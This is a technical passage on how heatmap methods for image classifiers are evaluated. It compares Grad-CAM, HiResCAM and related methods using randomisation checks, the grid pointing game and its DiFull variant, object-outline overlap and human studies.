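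Comparing heatmaps by eye after randomising the weights can also misjudge an accurate method. Gradient × input gives the exact contributions for a linear model, but on a handwritten digit with a black background it is zero outside the digit whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found that the shape of the input stayed visible in these heatmaps after randomisation, while the signs of the values changed. HiResCAM's heatmaps could keep the shape of the feature maps in the same way.

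The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition for even the simplest explanation method, but researchers sometimes treat it as sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its image classifier's heatmaps changed greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That may be true of this classifier, but the masked VGG-16 shows why the test can't establish it.

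### Later work

In a talk about the experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proposed the masked network and its two sets of images as a standard check for heatmap methods. The code and images are public, but there appears to be no independent replication or published rebuttal.

Some applied work repeats the criticism without testing it further. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025), a paper on detecting fake faces shown to a camera, warns that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight regions the model did not use. It proposes combining Grad-CAM with HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++. Whether this helps depends on how the maps are combined. Averaging them would keep some of the heat at unused positions, whereas multiplying them would remove it wherever HiResCAM is zero.

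Taimeskhanov and colleagues left ResNet for future work. One could keep a pooled head from using part of the image by averaging only the top rows of each map before classifying. The gradient would then be constant in those rows and zero below them, and Grad-CAM could again highlight the part that the head does not use.

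## Tests on grids of images

Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to train a special network so that they would know which part of an image it could use. A grid of several photographs allows a similar check on ordinary pretrained networks, including ResNets. The tester computes a heatmap for the class shown in one photograph and measures how much of it falls on the other photographs.

### The grid pointing game

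Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced this test in 2021 as the grid pointing game. Four photographs of four different classes form a 2 × 2 grid, and the tester computes one heatmap for each class. The cell that shows the class is the target. If $H_p^+$ is the heat at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, the localisation score for target cell $T$ is

$$s_T = \frac{\sum_{p \in T} H_p^+}{\sum_{p} H_p^+}.$$

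The score is 1 if all the positive heat lies in the target cell and 0.25 if the heat is the same everywhere, so 0.25 is the chance level.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used the game to compare eleven heatmap methods on VGG11 and ResNet18. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 0.99 probability, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They built 500 grids from these photographs, giving 2,000 heatmaps per method.

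The grids measure 448 × 448 pixels, twice the usual width and height. ResNet18 can process them unchanged because its pooled head averages feature maps of any size. VGG11's dense head needs a fixed input size, so Rao and colleagues slid it across the grid and averaged its scores. After the last max pooling, each photograph covers 7 × 7 positions and the full grid covers 14 × 14, so the head's 7 × 7 window fits in 64 places. A feature near the centre falls inside 49 of these windows, at a different position in each, so much of the difference between the head's weights at those positions averages out. The game is therefore a mild test of gradient averaging, even for VGG11.

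The score is undefined for a blank heatmap, which has no positive values. Rao and colleagues give blank heatmaps a score of zero, whereas *How to Probe* (2025), a paper on improving heatmaps, leaves them out. If a method often produces blank heatmaps, its scores may therefore not be comparable between papers.

### A low score can be correct

A heatmap with a low localisation score may still be faithful, because all four cells can influence every class score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly when shown alone. When they covered patches of the grid one at a time, covering parts of the second dog also changed the score for the first dog's breed, so a faithful heatmap for that breed should include both dogs.

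A photograph of one breed can be selected for its probability of 0.99 and still add a lot to the score for a similar breed. This is because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, and a lead of about 4.6 over a single competing class is enough to reach that probability.

Suppose the target cell contributes 8 to the class score in a network with a pooled head, the other dog contributes 4 and the remaining cells contribute nothing. A heatmap of the exact contributions would have a localisation score of 8/12, or 0.67. A heatmap that left out the other dog would score 1, although it would be less faithful.

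### A separate classifier for each cell

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues designed a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own copy of the classification head. The class score for the top-left cell then depends only on that cell, so any heat elsewhere is an error. The network uses its pretrained weights without further training.

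Rao and colleagues also place a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. A method that merely highlights everything resembling the class will highlight both corners. They compute heatmaps only for these two corners, so they need 1,000 grids for 2,000 heatmaps.

The result for Grad-CAM follows from its formula. Suppose each cell has $Z$ positions and the head is pooled. The class score for target cell $T$ is

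$$y_T = b + \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p \in T} A^k_p.$$

The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position in the target cell and zero in the other three cells. Grad-CAM averages it over all $4Z$ positions, which gives

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{4Z}\left(Z \cdot \frac{w_k}{Z} + 3Z \cdot 0\right) = \frac{w_k}{4Z}.$$

It then applies this weight to the whole grid:

$$G_p = \frac{1}{4Z} \sum_k w_k A^k_p \quad \text{for every position } p.$$

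As with the masked VGG-16, rescaling removes the effect of the zeros, so the heatmap highlights the second object as if the head were connected to it. The element-wise map is four times $G_p$ inside the target cell and zero outside it.

If the two objects are identical and nothing else produces heat, each corner gets half the heat and the localisation score is 0.5. The element-wise map scores 1 at its original size, but enlarging it to the size of the image spreads a little heat across the borders. On ResNet18, bilinear interpolation would reduce the score to about 0.96 if the heat in the target cell were uniform.

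In a network with a pooled head, the DiFull heads for both corners use the same class weights, so the two Grad-CAM heatmaps are identical. The two photographs are different, so one corner may get more heat than the other. If one gets three quarters of the heat, the two scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The scores can't add up to more than 1, so Grad-CAM's average on DiFull can't exceed 0.5 for such a network.

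With a dense head, as in VGG11, the gradients vary within the target cell, so the two heatmaps can differ and the limit of 0.5 is no longer strict. Grad-CAM still takes its weights from the target cell and applies them to the whole grid.

### A less artificial version

No ordinary network has a separate head for each quarter of the image, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is artificial. They therefore added DiPart, which passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers together and separates only the heads. Each activation can then depend on pixels from a neighbouring photograph, so some heat just outside the target cell can be correct. The results were very similar to those for DiFull. For pixel-level methods on VGG11, extra heat appeared only in a narrow strip around the target cell.

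DiPart also shows that Grad-CAM cannot detect whether a ResNet uses all four cells of the grid or only one. If a pooled head averages the whole grid, the gradient is $w_k/(4Z)$ everywhere, which equals the channel weight derived above for separate heads. The activations are also the same in both cases, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap, which is correct only for the network that uses all four cells.

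### Results at the last layer

Rao and colleagues report the localisation scores only as box plots, but they describe the main differences in the text. On the ordinary grid, Grad-CAM located the target cell well at the last layer. The element-wise map and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, did about equally well. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM and the element-wise map had to agree, apart from small differences from enlarging the maps, because the head is pooled.

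Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which all use one weight per feature map, scored lower on DiFull than on the ordinary grid. LayerCAM, which keeps the positive gradients at their own positions, did not show this drop. Both LayerCAM and the element-wise map had nearly perfect scores on DiFull.

A lower score could also come from heat in the two cells with unrelated classes. To check this, Rao and colleagues sorted the heatmaps by score, divided them into six groups and averaged each group. As the derivation predicts, Grad-CAM's heat was concentrated in the two corners that showed the same class, particularly in the groups with the highest scores.

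Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated the tests on VGG19 and ResNet152, again with 2,000 heatmaps per method and setting. They found the same pattern, and similar results for five other networks. The 2022 study also tested a smaller VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, with 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids. The methods behaved much as they had on ImageNet, although scores were generally lower on the larger grids, where chance performance is 0.11.

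Later work supports the good result on ordinary grids. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that Grad-CAM had the highest localisation score at the last layer on every network except ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Grad-CAM's scores stayed about the same in a stricter version of the test that adds noise to the images.

### What the scores can establish

The two tests detect different faults, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The table shows what the formulas imply at the last layer of a network with a pooled head, before the heatmaps are enlarged. The last method in the table uses only the size of the gradient, not the activations.

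| Method | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise map | Depends on the evidence in each cell | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Same as the element-wise map | At most 0.5 on average |
| LayerCAM | Depends on the positive evidence in each cell | 1 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.25 | 1 |

The size of the gradient is the same everywhere on the ordinary grid, so it contains no information about where the object is. The gradient still gets a perfect score on DiFull because it is zero outside the target cell. A perfect DiFull score therefore doesn't show that a heatmap is useful.

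The same caution applies to LayerCAM. On the ordinary grid with VGG11, Rao and colleagues found that LayerCAM and most of the single-weight methods, but not Grad-CAM, still located the target poorly in about half of the heatmaps. LayerCAM ignores negative gradients, so it can highlight a cell whose evidence mostly counts against the class. DiFull can't reveal this fault because it disconnects the other cells. Neither test can show whether the heat is in the right place within the target cell.

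A perfect score on one network may not carry over to another that computes the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network using fixed rules for each layer. With the rules Rao and colleagues used, it did well on DiFull. They then added a layer with two units that respond to the disconnected cells and whose effects cancel out. The class scores stayed the same, but LRP now placed nearly all the heat in its heatmap on the disconnected cells.

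Grad-CAM's drop on DiFull confirms the effect of averaging on pretrained networks, but the size of the drop depends on the repeated class. With four different classes, Grad-CAM's heatmap and score for a ResNet would be nearly the same on DiFull as on the ordinary grid. The score would be good only because the other cells contained few features of the target class.

The drop also doesn't mean that Grad-CAM is wrong about an ordinary ResNet, whose pooled head uses both objects. The DiFull result matters when the output depends on one part of the image. Rao and colleagues mention that this could be important in practice for models that learn to base their decisions on a fixed region.

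### Earlier layers

An earlier layer would give a finer heatmap and explain more of the network, but Grad-CAM is much worse at locating objects there. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this for a 200-layer ResNet, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal at the last convolutional layer and throughout the last set of blocks, where the feature maps all have the same size. It failed to locate the animal in earlier sets, where the feature maps are larger. They saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, but presented examples rather than scores.

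Rao and colleagues measured how localisation on the ordinary grid varied with layer depth in seven networks: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet18, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. In all of them, Grad-CAM's average localisation score was poor except near the last layer. The element-wise map and integrated gradients improved more steadily from the input to the last layer.

Many comparisons between methods are unfair because researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where it has to explain only the layers after it, but apply pixel-level methods at the input, where they have to explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layer, several of the apparent differences disappeared.

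At the input, the single-weight methods had a median score below 0.25 on VGG11. An image has three channels (red, green and blue), so Grad-CAM has three weights there, and the heat at each pixel depends only on its colour. Grad-CAM therefore can't distinguish a brown dog from a brown sofa. A constant heatmap would score higher if the other cells contained more of the highlighted colours than the target did.

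### Why early layers do worse

Three plausible causes are averaging the gradients, features that are less specific to a class, and noise in the gradients. Each affects some methods more than others.

Noisy gradients are unlikely to be the main reason for Grad-CAM's poor results. Ablation-CAM, which uses no gradients but, like Grad-CAM, gives each feature map a single weight, also scored poorly except near the last layer.

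Using a single weight for each feature map makes the heatmap less accurate when the features are less specific. At the last layer, a filter may respond mostly to dogs, so weighting its whole feature map still largely highlights the dog. An early filter may respond to edges in every photograph. Suppose such a filter has an activation of 1 in each of the four cells. The gradients are 2 in the target cell, −1 in one other cell and 0 in the remaining two. The mean gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives all four cells the same heat and scores 0.25. The element-wise map has values of 2, −1, 0 and 0, and it scores 1 because only positive values count.

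The gradients can contain the object's location even when the activations don't, and averaging discards it. In DiFull, which isolates this effect, the element-wise map and LayerCAM scored nearly perfectly at early layers too, although they use the same unspecific features as Grad-CAM. They keep the zero gradients at positions the head can't use, whereas Grad-CAM applies its weights to the whole grid.

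On the ordinary grid, however, the element-wise map also did poorly at the input and at a middle layer, even though it keeps the gradients in place. At the input, its positive values were nearly as common outside the target cell as inside. Rao and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients. Noise can't cause the same problem on DiFull because the gradients outside the target cell are exactly zero.

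The evidence therefore suggests that Grad-CAM fails at early layers mainly because it combines unspecific features with a single weight, while position-wise maps fail mainly because of noise. Replacing Grad-CAM with the element-wise map at an early layer would remove the first problem, but the map would still be noisy.

### Blurring pixel-level maps

If noise hides the location of the object in a pixel-level map, averaging neighbouring values should make it visible again. Rao and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps. If $E_q$ is the value at pixel $q$, the blurred value at pixel $p$ is

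$$S_p = \sum_q \kappa_{p-q}\, E_q,$$

where the weights $\kappa$ add up to 1 and get smaller with distance. The blur covers a square $K$ pixels wide and has a standard deviation of $K/4$.

This also averages, but only over nearby values, so it keeps the approximate location. It also averages the products of gradient and activation, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first and then multiplies the average by the activations at every location in the image.

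Blurring helps because positive and negative values can cancel before the localisation score discards the negative ones. Suppose the target cell contains 3 and −1, and another cell contains 2 and −2. The positive values are 3 and 2, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Averaging within each cell changes both values to 1 in the target and to 0 in the other cell, which raises the score to 1.

On VGG11, blurring improved the scores of both integrated gradients and gradient × input (the element-wise map at the input). With $K = 257$, integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explain the whole network. Scores on DiFull fell slightly because the blur spread some heat across the borders between cells.

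Blurring also made the two methods more likely to do well or badly on the same grids. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of each pixel-level method on the ordinary grid. The figures for VGG11 and ResNet18 come from the 2022 study, and the others from the 2023 extension.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Blurred, $K = 129$ | Gradient × input | Blurred, $K = 129$ |
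|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

These correlations suggest that the pixel-level maps contained information about location that noise had hidden. They don't measure faithfulness, since both methods could do badly on the same grids.

Blurring gradient × input hardly helped on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales its inputs to centre them on zero. An input's sign then depends on whether it is above or below average, which makes the signs of the contributions close to random and leaves much of the evidence in the bias terms. Gradient × input omits those terms, so blurring cannot restore them. Rao and colleagues tested this explanation on VGG11 with batch normalisation and again saw no consistent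 improvement from larger blurs. The missing bias terms are therefore another reason for poor maps at early layers, at least in networks with batch normalisation. Grabska-Barwińska's experiments on ResNet-50, described earlier, also support this explanation.

Rao and colleagues also compared blurring with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image. They used 15 copies and chose the best noise level between 1% and 30%. Blurring located the target considerably better, except for gradient × input on ResNet18, and took a fraction of the computation.

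The LRP results show that a pixel-level method can localise well without blurring. In the 2023 extension by Rao and colleagues, LRP scored high at every depth when its rules passed back only positive contributions through the convolutional layers. When the rules gave little or no extra weight to positive contributions, it scored poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues think the successful rules largely preserve the signs of the last layer's map back to the pixels. A high score at the input may therefore reflect good localisation at the last layer, while the map leaves out negative evidence from the layers in between.

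### Can a single weight work in early layers?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, argue that single channel weights can make use of early layers if the gradients are less noisy. They wanted sharper heatmaps for segmentation, which marks every pixel that belongs to an object. Their method, LTGrad-CAM, removes all negative gradients and optionally the smallest positive ones before averaging:

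$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p:\, g^k_p > \delta_k} g^k_p.$$

The threshold $\delta_k$ is either zero or a chosen percentile of the positive gradients in feature map $k$. LTGrad-CAM computes a heatmap after each of VGG16's five convolutional stages, enlarges all five to the same size and adds them.

Dong and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of objects. They turned each heatmap into a segmentation with an automatic threshold and measured the mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7% and 14.0% at the first four stages and 25.3% at the last. Adding all five heatmaps without the new step gave 21.6%, so the early stages made the result worse.

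The next table shows the effect of removing gradients. The second dataset, KSDD2, contains photographs of industrial surfaces, some of which have defects.

| Method | Stages | PASCAL VOC (%) | KSDD2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| LTGrad-CAM, negative gradients removed | Last | 26.2 | Not given |
| LTGrad-CAM, negative gradients removed | All five | 26.9 | 33.0 |
| LTGrad-CAM, smallest 20% of positive gradients also removed | All five | 28.3 | 35.4 |
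| LayerCAM | Last | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| LayerCAM | All five | 30.8 | 28.9 |

On PASCAL VOC, adding the four early stages lowered the result when negative gradients were included, but raised it slightly, from 26.2% to 26.9%, when they were removed. The result reached 28.3% with the higher threshold, but Dong and colleagues give no result for the last stage alone at that threshold, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the early stages. LayerCAM gained far more from the early stages, rising from 26.1% to 30.8%. Position-wise weights therefore seem better at using early features when there are many kinds of objects to tell apart.

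LTGrad-CAM did better than LayerCAM on KSDD2. Using a single weight per feature map may matter less there because the network only has to recognise defects. If an early filter responds to scratches and little else on a plain surface, its feature map shows where the defect is. An edge filter would be much less informative on a photograph of a street.

These results support a narrower claim, that early feature maps can sharpen a heatmap that also includes the last stage. They don't show that single weights work in early layers alone, because the only separate results Dong and colleagues report for the early stages are without gradient removal. In the summed heatmap, the last stage can supply the object's rough location and the earlier stages its edges. Two positions with the same early activations can still get different heat if their activations differ in a later stage.

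Also, the measure is overlap with the object, not faithfulness. Removing gradients changes the channel weights, but each feature map still gets only one weight. On DiFull, LTGrad-CAM would highlight the second object too, because that object's features are active in a cell that the head can't use. Running LTGrad-CAM on ordinary grids with only the early stages would test the claim more directly.

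## Tests against object outlines and human judgement

Most localisation benchmarks use single photographs instead of grids, and compare the heatmap with a box or outline a person has drawn around the object. Grad-CAM does well on many of these benchmarks, and averaging the gradients can raise its score even when it makes the heatmap less faithful. This is because a feature that the network uses in one place is often active across the whole object.

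Take the feature map with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 0 again, and suppose a dog covers positions 1 and 2. The dense layer has weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the whole class score comes from position 1. To compare a heatmap with the dog's outline, the tester keeps the positions with at least half of the maximum heat and computes their overlap with the dog, measured as intersection over union. Grad-CAM's values are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0, so it highlights both dog positions and its overlap is 100%. The element-wise map highlights only position 1, so its overlap is 50%. Grad-CAM scores higher because it also highlights position 2, which does not affect the class score.

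The two positions could also show two separate dogs. Outlines for a class usually include every object of that class, so heat on a dog the network ignored still counts as correct. In DiFull, the grid test with separate heads, the same heat counts as an error.

### Boxes on ImageNet

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the ImageNet challenge, in which a program has to name the object in each photograph and draw a box around it. An answer is correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps a human-drawn box by at least 50%. The program gets one guess under top-1 scoring and five under top-5, each with its own box. Grad-CAM's box surrounds the largest connected region where the heat exceeds 15% of its maximum.

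| Method and network | Top-1 localisation error (%) | Top-5 localisation error (%) | Top-1 classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Pixel gradients, original VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP, original VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

The last method, c-MWP, traces the output back through the network as a series of probabilities.

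Grad-CAM had the lowest top-1 error, but its narrow lead over CAM comes from the classifier, not the heatmaps. Grad-CAM used the original VGG-16, which classified 69.62% of the photographs correctly. Both the class and the box were correct for 43.49% of all photographs, or 62.5% of those classified correctly. For CAM's rebuilt network, the three figures are 66.60%, 42.80% and 64.3%. CAM's boxes were therefore slightly more accurate when the class was right, and CAM also had the lower top-5 error.

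This comparison can't show whether averaging matters, because the two methods explain different networks.

As mentioned earlier, taking the maximum gradient instead of the mean raised the top-1 error only from 59.65% to 59.96%, or by about 155 of the 50,000 photographs. (Both figures are higher than 56.51% because this test used one crop of each photograph instead of ten.)

Taking the absolute values of the gradients discards whether a feature counts for or against the class. This should make the heatmap less faithful, yet it lowered the error to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test does not fully measure whether a heatmap can tell classes apart. When they blocked negative gradients at each ReLU, as guided backpropagation does, the error also fell, though only slightly, to 59.14%, but the heatmaps became worse at separating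 a cat from a dog.

Their faithfulness test, in which they covered patches of the image, also ranks the methods differently. On ImageNet, c-MWP's boxes were much worse than CAM's, but its heatmaps agreed slightly better with the effect of covering patches (rank correlation of 0.220, against 0.208 for CAM). The difference is small and the two tests used different photographs, but the results don't suggest that better boxes mean a more faithful heatmap.

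### The pointing game

The pointing game, after which the grid tests are named, needs no threshold because it uses only the hottest pixel in each heatmap. The tester chooses a class that is present in the photograph and counts a hit if the hottest pixel in the heatmap for that class lies on an object of the class. The accuracy is the share of hits.

Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the original game never tests absent classes. If a photograph contains a zebra but no bird, a method could highlight the zebra in its heatmap for "bird" without losing points, because the game only tests the bird heatmap on photographs that contain a bird. In their modified version, they computed heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes and treated a class as rejected if its heatmap's maximum value was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP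 60.30%.

This score combines pointing at objects with detecting absent classes, and the paper does not report the two separately. The network's class scores could detect absent classes without any heatmap. The network was also a GoogLeNet, which normally has a pooled head. If this version kept that head and the heatmaps came from the last layer, the element-wise map would have scored the same as Grad-CAM.

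How a benchmark handles ties can also affect the results. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which introduces a family of heatmap methods, used the pointing game on 565 ImageNet photographs with pixel-accurate outlines. Its evaluation software, Quantus, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for hottest lies on the object. Some methods give the same value to a whole block of pixels, so they can score a hit even if the hottest block overlaps the object by only one pixel.

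To measure this advantage, the study computed the expected accuracy when one of the tied pixels is drawn at random:

| Method | Network | Typical number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | ViT-B/16 | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 |
| LIME | VGG-16 | 1,103 | 0.972 | 0.826 |
| TIBAV | ViT-B/16 | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 1 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
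| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.862 |

KernelSHAP and LIME assign scores to irregular patches of similar pixels, and TIBAV assigns them to the 16 × 16 pixel patches of a transformer. Grad-CAM's grid is at least as coarse as TIBAV's, but interpolation usually leaves a single hottest pixel, so Grad-CAM's accuracy barely changed. Blank heatmaps may account for some of the remaining drop, because when every value is zero, all pixels tie for hottest and the map counts as a hit.

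Much of Grad-CAM's lead over SmoothGrad, a pixel-level method, comes from its smoother heatmaps. A single stray pixel can make a noisy heatmap miss, even if most of its heat is on the object. When the study averaged every heatmap over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, accuracy on VGG-16 rose from 0.830 to 0.920 for Grad-CAM and from 0.782 to 0.915 for SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM's lead shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 0.5.

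### Overlap with outlines in PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on networks for which the two methods can differ. Their versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 each end in a single dense layer, so HiResCAM gives the exact contributions. They trained the networks on 7,087 photographs labelled only with the classes they contain, and tested the heatmaps on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 with outlines for 20 classes.

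Overlap depends heavily on the threshold that separates highlighted from unhighlighted positions. Suppose an object covers four positions with heat of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there is no heat elsewhere. A threshold of 0.15 gives an overlap of 75%, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 50%. Squaring the values to 1, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 keeps the positions in the same order but lowers the overlap at a threshold of 0.15 to 50%. A fixed threshold can therefore give one method a higher overlap just because of how its values are spread.

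Draelos and Carin avoided this by trying 49 thresholds, from 0.02 to 0.98, and using the best one for each method, class and network. This is fairer than using a single threshold, but finding the best one requires outlines, which a user looking for unlabelled objects doesn't have. The scores are also inflated if the same photographs are used to choose the threshold and measure the overlap. *Playing the Network Backward* chooses its methods' settings on 50 separate photographs, which avoids that problem for those settings.

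The average overlap on DenseNet-121 was 29.4% for Grad-CAM and 28.9% for HiResCAM. On ResNet-34, the figures were 31.8% and 29.1%. These averages give more weight to common classes such as "person", on which Grad-CAM did much better with ResNet-34. If every class counted equally, the gap on ResNet-34 would shrink from 2.7 to 2.0 percentage points. HiResCAM had the higher overlap for 9 of the 20 classes on DenseNet-121 and for 5 on ResNet-34, with two ties. Without margins of error, the half-point gap on DenseNet-121 is too small to establish a difference.

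Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM did better because it expands the highlighted area beyond the positions the network used. They traced the calculation for one photograph through the 14 feature maps that contributed most to either heatmap. Averaging gave more emphasis to feature maps that happened to cover more of the object, as in the dog example.

In another photograph, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "potted plant" covers only the plant, which suggests that the network recognised the plant itself. HiResCAM's heatmap also covers other parts of the scene. According to the exact contributions, the network relied partly on those surroundings, which Grad-CAM's heatmap leaves out. Grad-CAM nevertheless had a higher average overlap for potted plants on ResNet-34, at 19.5% against HiResCAM's 15.0%.

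### What people preferred

Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two kinds of heatmap. They randomly chose 250 pairs, each made up of a photograph and a class, and showed the ResNet-34 heatmaps from both methods side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. For each pair, five workers answered which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. They could also answer that the two were similar. In total, 42 workers gave 3,750 answers.

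Workers more often called Grad-CAM's highlighted area bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother or rounder in all 20, and more focused on the object in 18. The results for individual classes are uncertain because each class has only 12 or 13 pairs on average, but the overall direction is clear.

The workers' idea of focus did not always match the measured overlap on the same network:

| Class | Overlap, Grad-CAM (%) | Overlap, HiResCAM (%) | Grad-CAM more focused (% of answers) | HiResCAM more focused (% of answers) |
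|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 80 | 13 |
| Person | 29.4 | 23.5 | 65 | 22 |
| Airplane | 36.0 | 36.0 | 60 | 14 |
| Bird | 29.4 | 30.9 | 61 | 26 |
| Train | 41.5 | 43.0 | 62 | 16 |
| Potted plant | 19.5 | 15.0 | 40 | 45 |

For birds and trains, workers usually found Grad-CAM more focused, although HiResCAM had the higher overlap. The sample of photographs may partly explain this. The workers also judged the whole coloured heatmap, whereas overlap was measured at the best threshold for each class. A large, smooth blob may look more like a highlighted object to them.

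The workers had no way of knowing what the network had used, and none of the questions were about that. Their preference for Grad-CAM is therefore evidence about how its heatmaps look. This preference may explain why researchers who check heatmaps by eye find Grad-CAM convincing.

Selvaraju and colleagues had also run human studies, but with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. In one study, 43 workers saw heatmaps for photographs containing two kinds of object and had to identify which one each heatmap showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. This tests whether a heatmap is specific to a class, but a heatmap can point to the right object and still highlight parts of it that the network ignored.

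In the other study, 54 workers compared heatmaps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers could identify the better network from the heatmaps. But Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which means people can find heatmaps helpful even if they barely depend on the trained weights.

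Comparing heatmaps with human attention has a similar limit, because even a perfectly faithful heatmap will correlate poorly with human attention if the network answers from different evidence than people do. For 1,374 question-image pairs, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heatmaps for a question-answering network with maps of where people had looked to answer the same question. The rank correlation was 0.136, which is low but above chance.

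### Distances to the "locations used"

Draelos and Carin separately measure correctness as the distance between each heatmap and the "locations the model used". HiResCAM's distance is 0 for every class on both networks. Grad-CAM's ranges from 0.70 to 2.80 on DenseNet-121 and from 0.63 to 3.03 on ResNet-34.

The zeros follow from a definition rather than from the experiment. Draelos and Carin define the locations the model used as the exact contributions, which for a single dense layer are the HiResCAM map. They therefore measured HiResCAM's distance from itself, which is zero for any photograph and any weights. The proof given earlier supports this definition, and the table adds no further evidence.

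The Grad-CAM numbers are useful as a measure of the distance between the two methods' heatmaps. They show that in two networks with dense heads, trained normally on photographs, the gradients varied enough between positions for averaging to change the heatmaps. The size of the change is hard to judge from them because the distance depends on the scale of the heatmaps.

The distances are also not clearly related to overlap. On ResNet-34, the two methods' heatmaps were furthest apart for airplanes, with a distance of 3.03, but had the same average overlap of 36.0%. They were closest for sofas, with a distance of 0.63, although this class had the largest difference in overlap. Two heatmaps can evidently cover an object equally well while differing in which positions they mark as important.

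### Lung findings in chest CT scans

On photographs, averaging often made the heatmap look more plausible. Draelos and Carin found the opposite in chest CT scans. They used AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in three-dimensional scans, and a dataset of 36,316 scans labelled for 83 abnormalities. In two examples where the network predicted a lung abnormality, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

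A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject the network, thinking it had learned a shortcut. With another scan, the same kind of error could make a network that does use a shortcut look sound. The network and scan were the same for both methods, so the heatmaps differed only because the methods combine gradients and activations differently.

The examples don't show how often this happens, because Draelos and Carin selected them as illustrations. The paper also doesn't state whether AxialNet ends in the single dense layer that their proof requires, so we can't assume the proof applies. The main reason to believe HiResCAM here is then that the lungs are the plausible place to look for a lung abnormality, but Draelos and Carin reject plausibility as a test of whether an explanation is correct. A more direct check would be to cover the lungs and then the heart, and compare the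 changes in the network's output.

### Whether overlap can measure correctness

Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate heatmap will overlap little with the train, and a researcher who relies on overlap would blame the heatmap for the network's behaviour. They apply the same objection to studies in which people rate how well a heatmap matches an object, since those people are estimating something close to overlap.

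Measuring how much a heatmap overlaps an object's outline is appealing partly because no better test is readily available. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain that a network gives one output for many input features, so infinitely many sets of importance scores could account for that output. An outline records where the object is, which the annotator knows without looking at the network, so it can't supply the missing correct scores.

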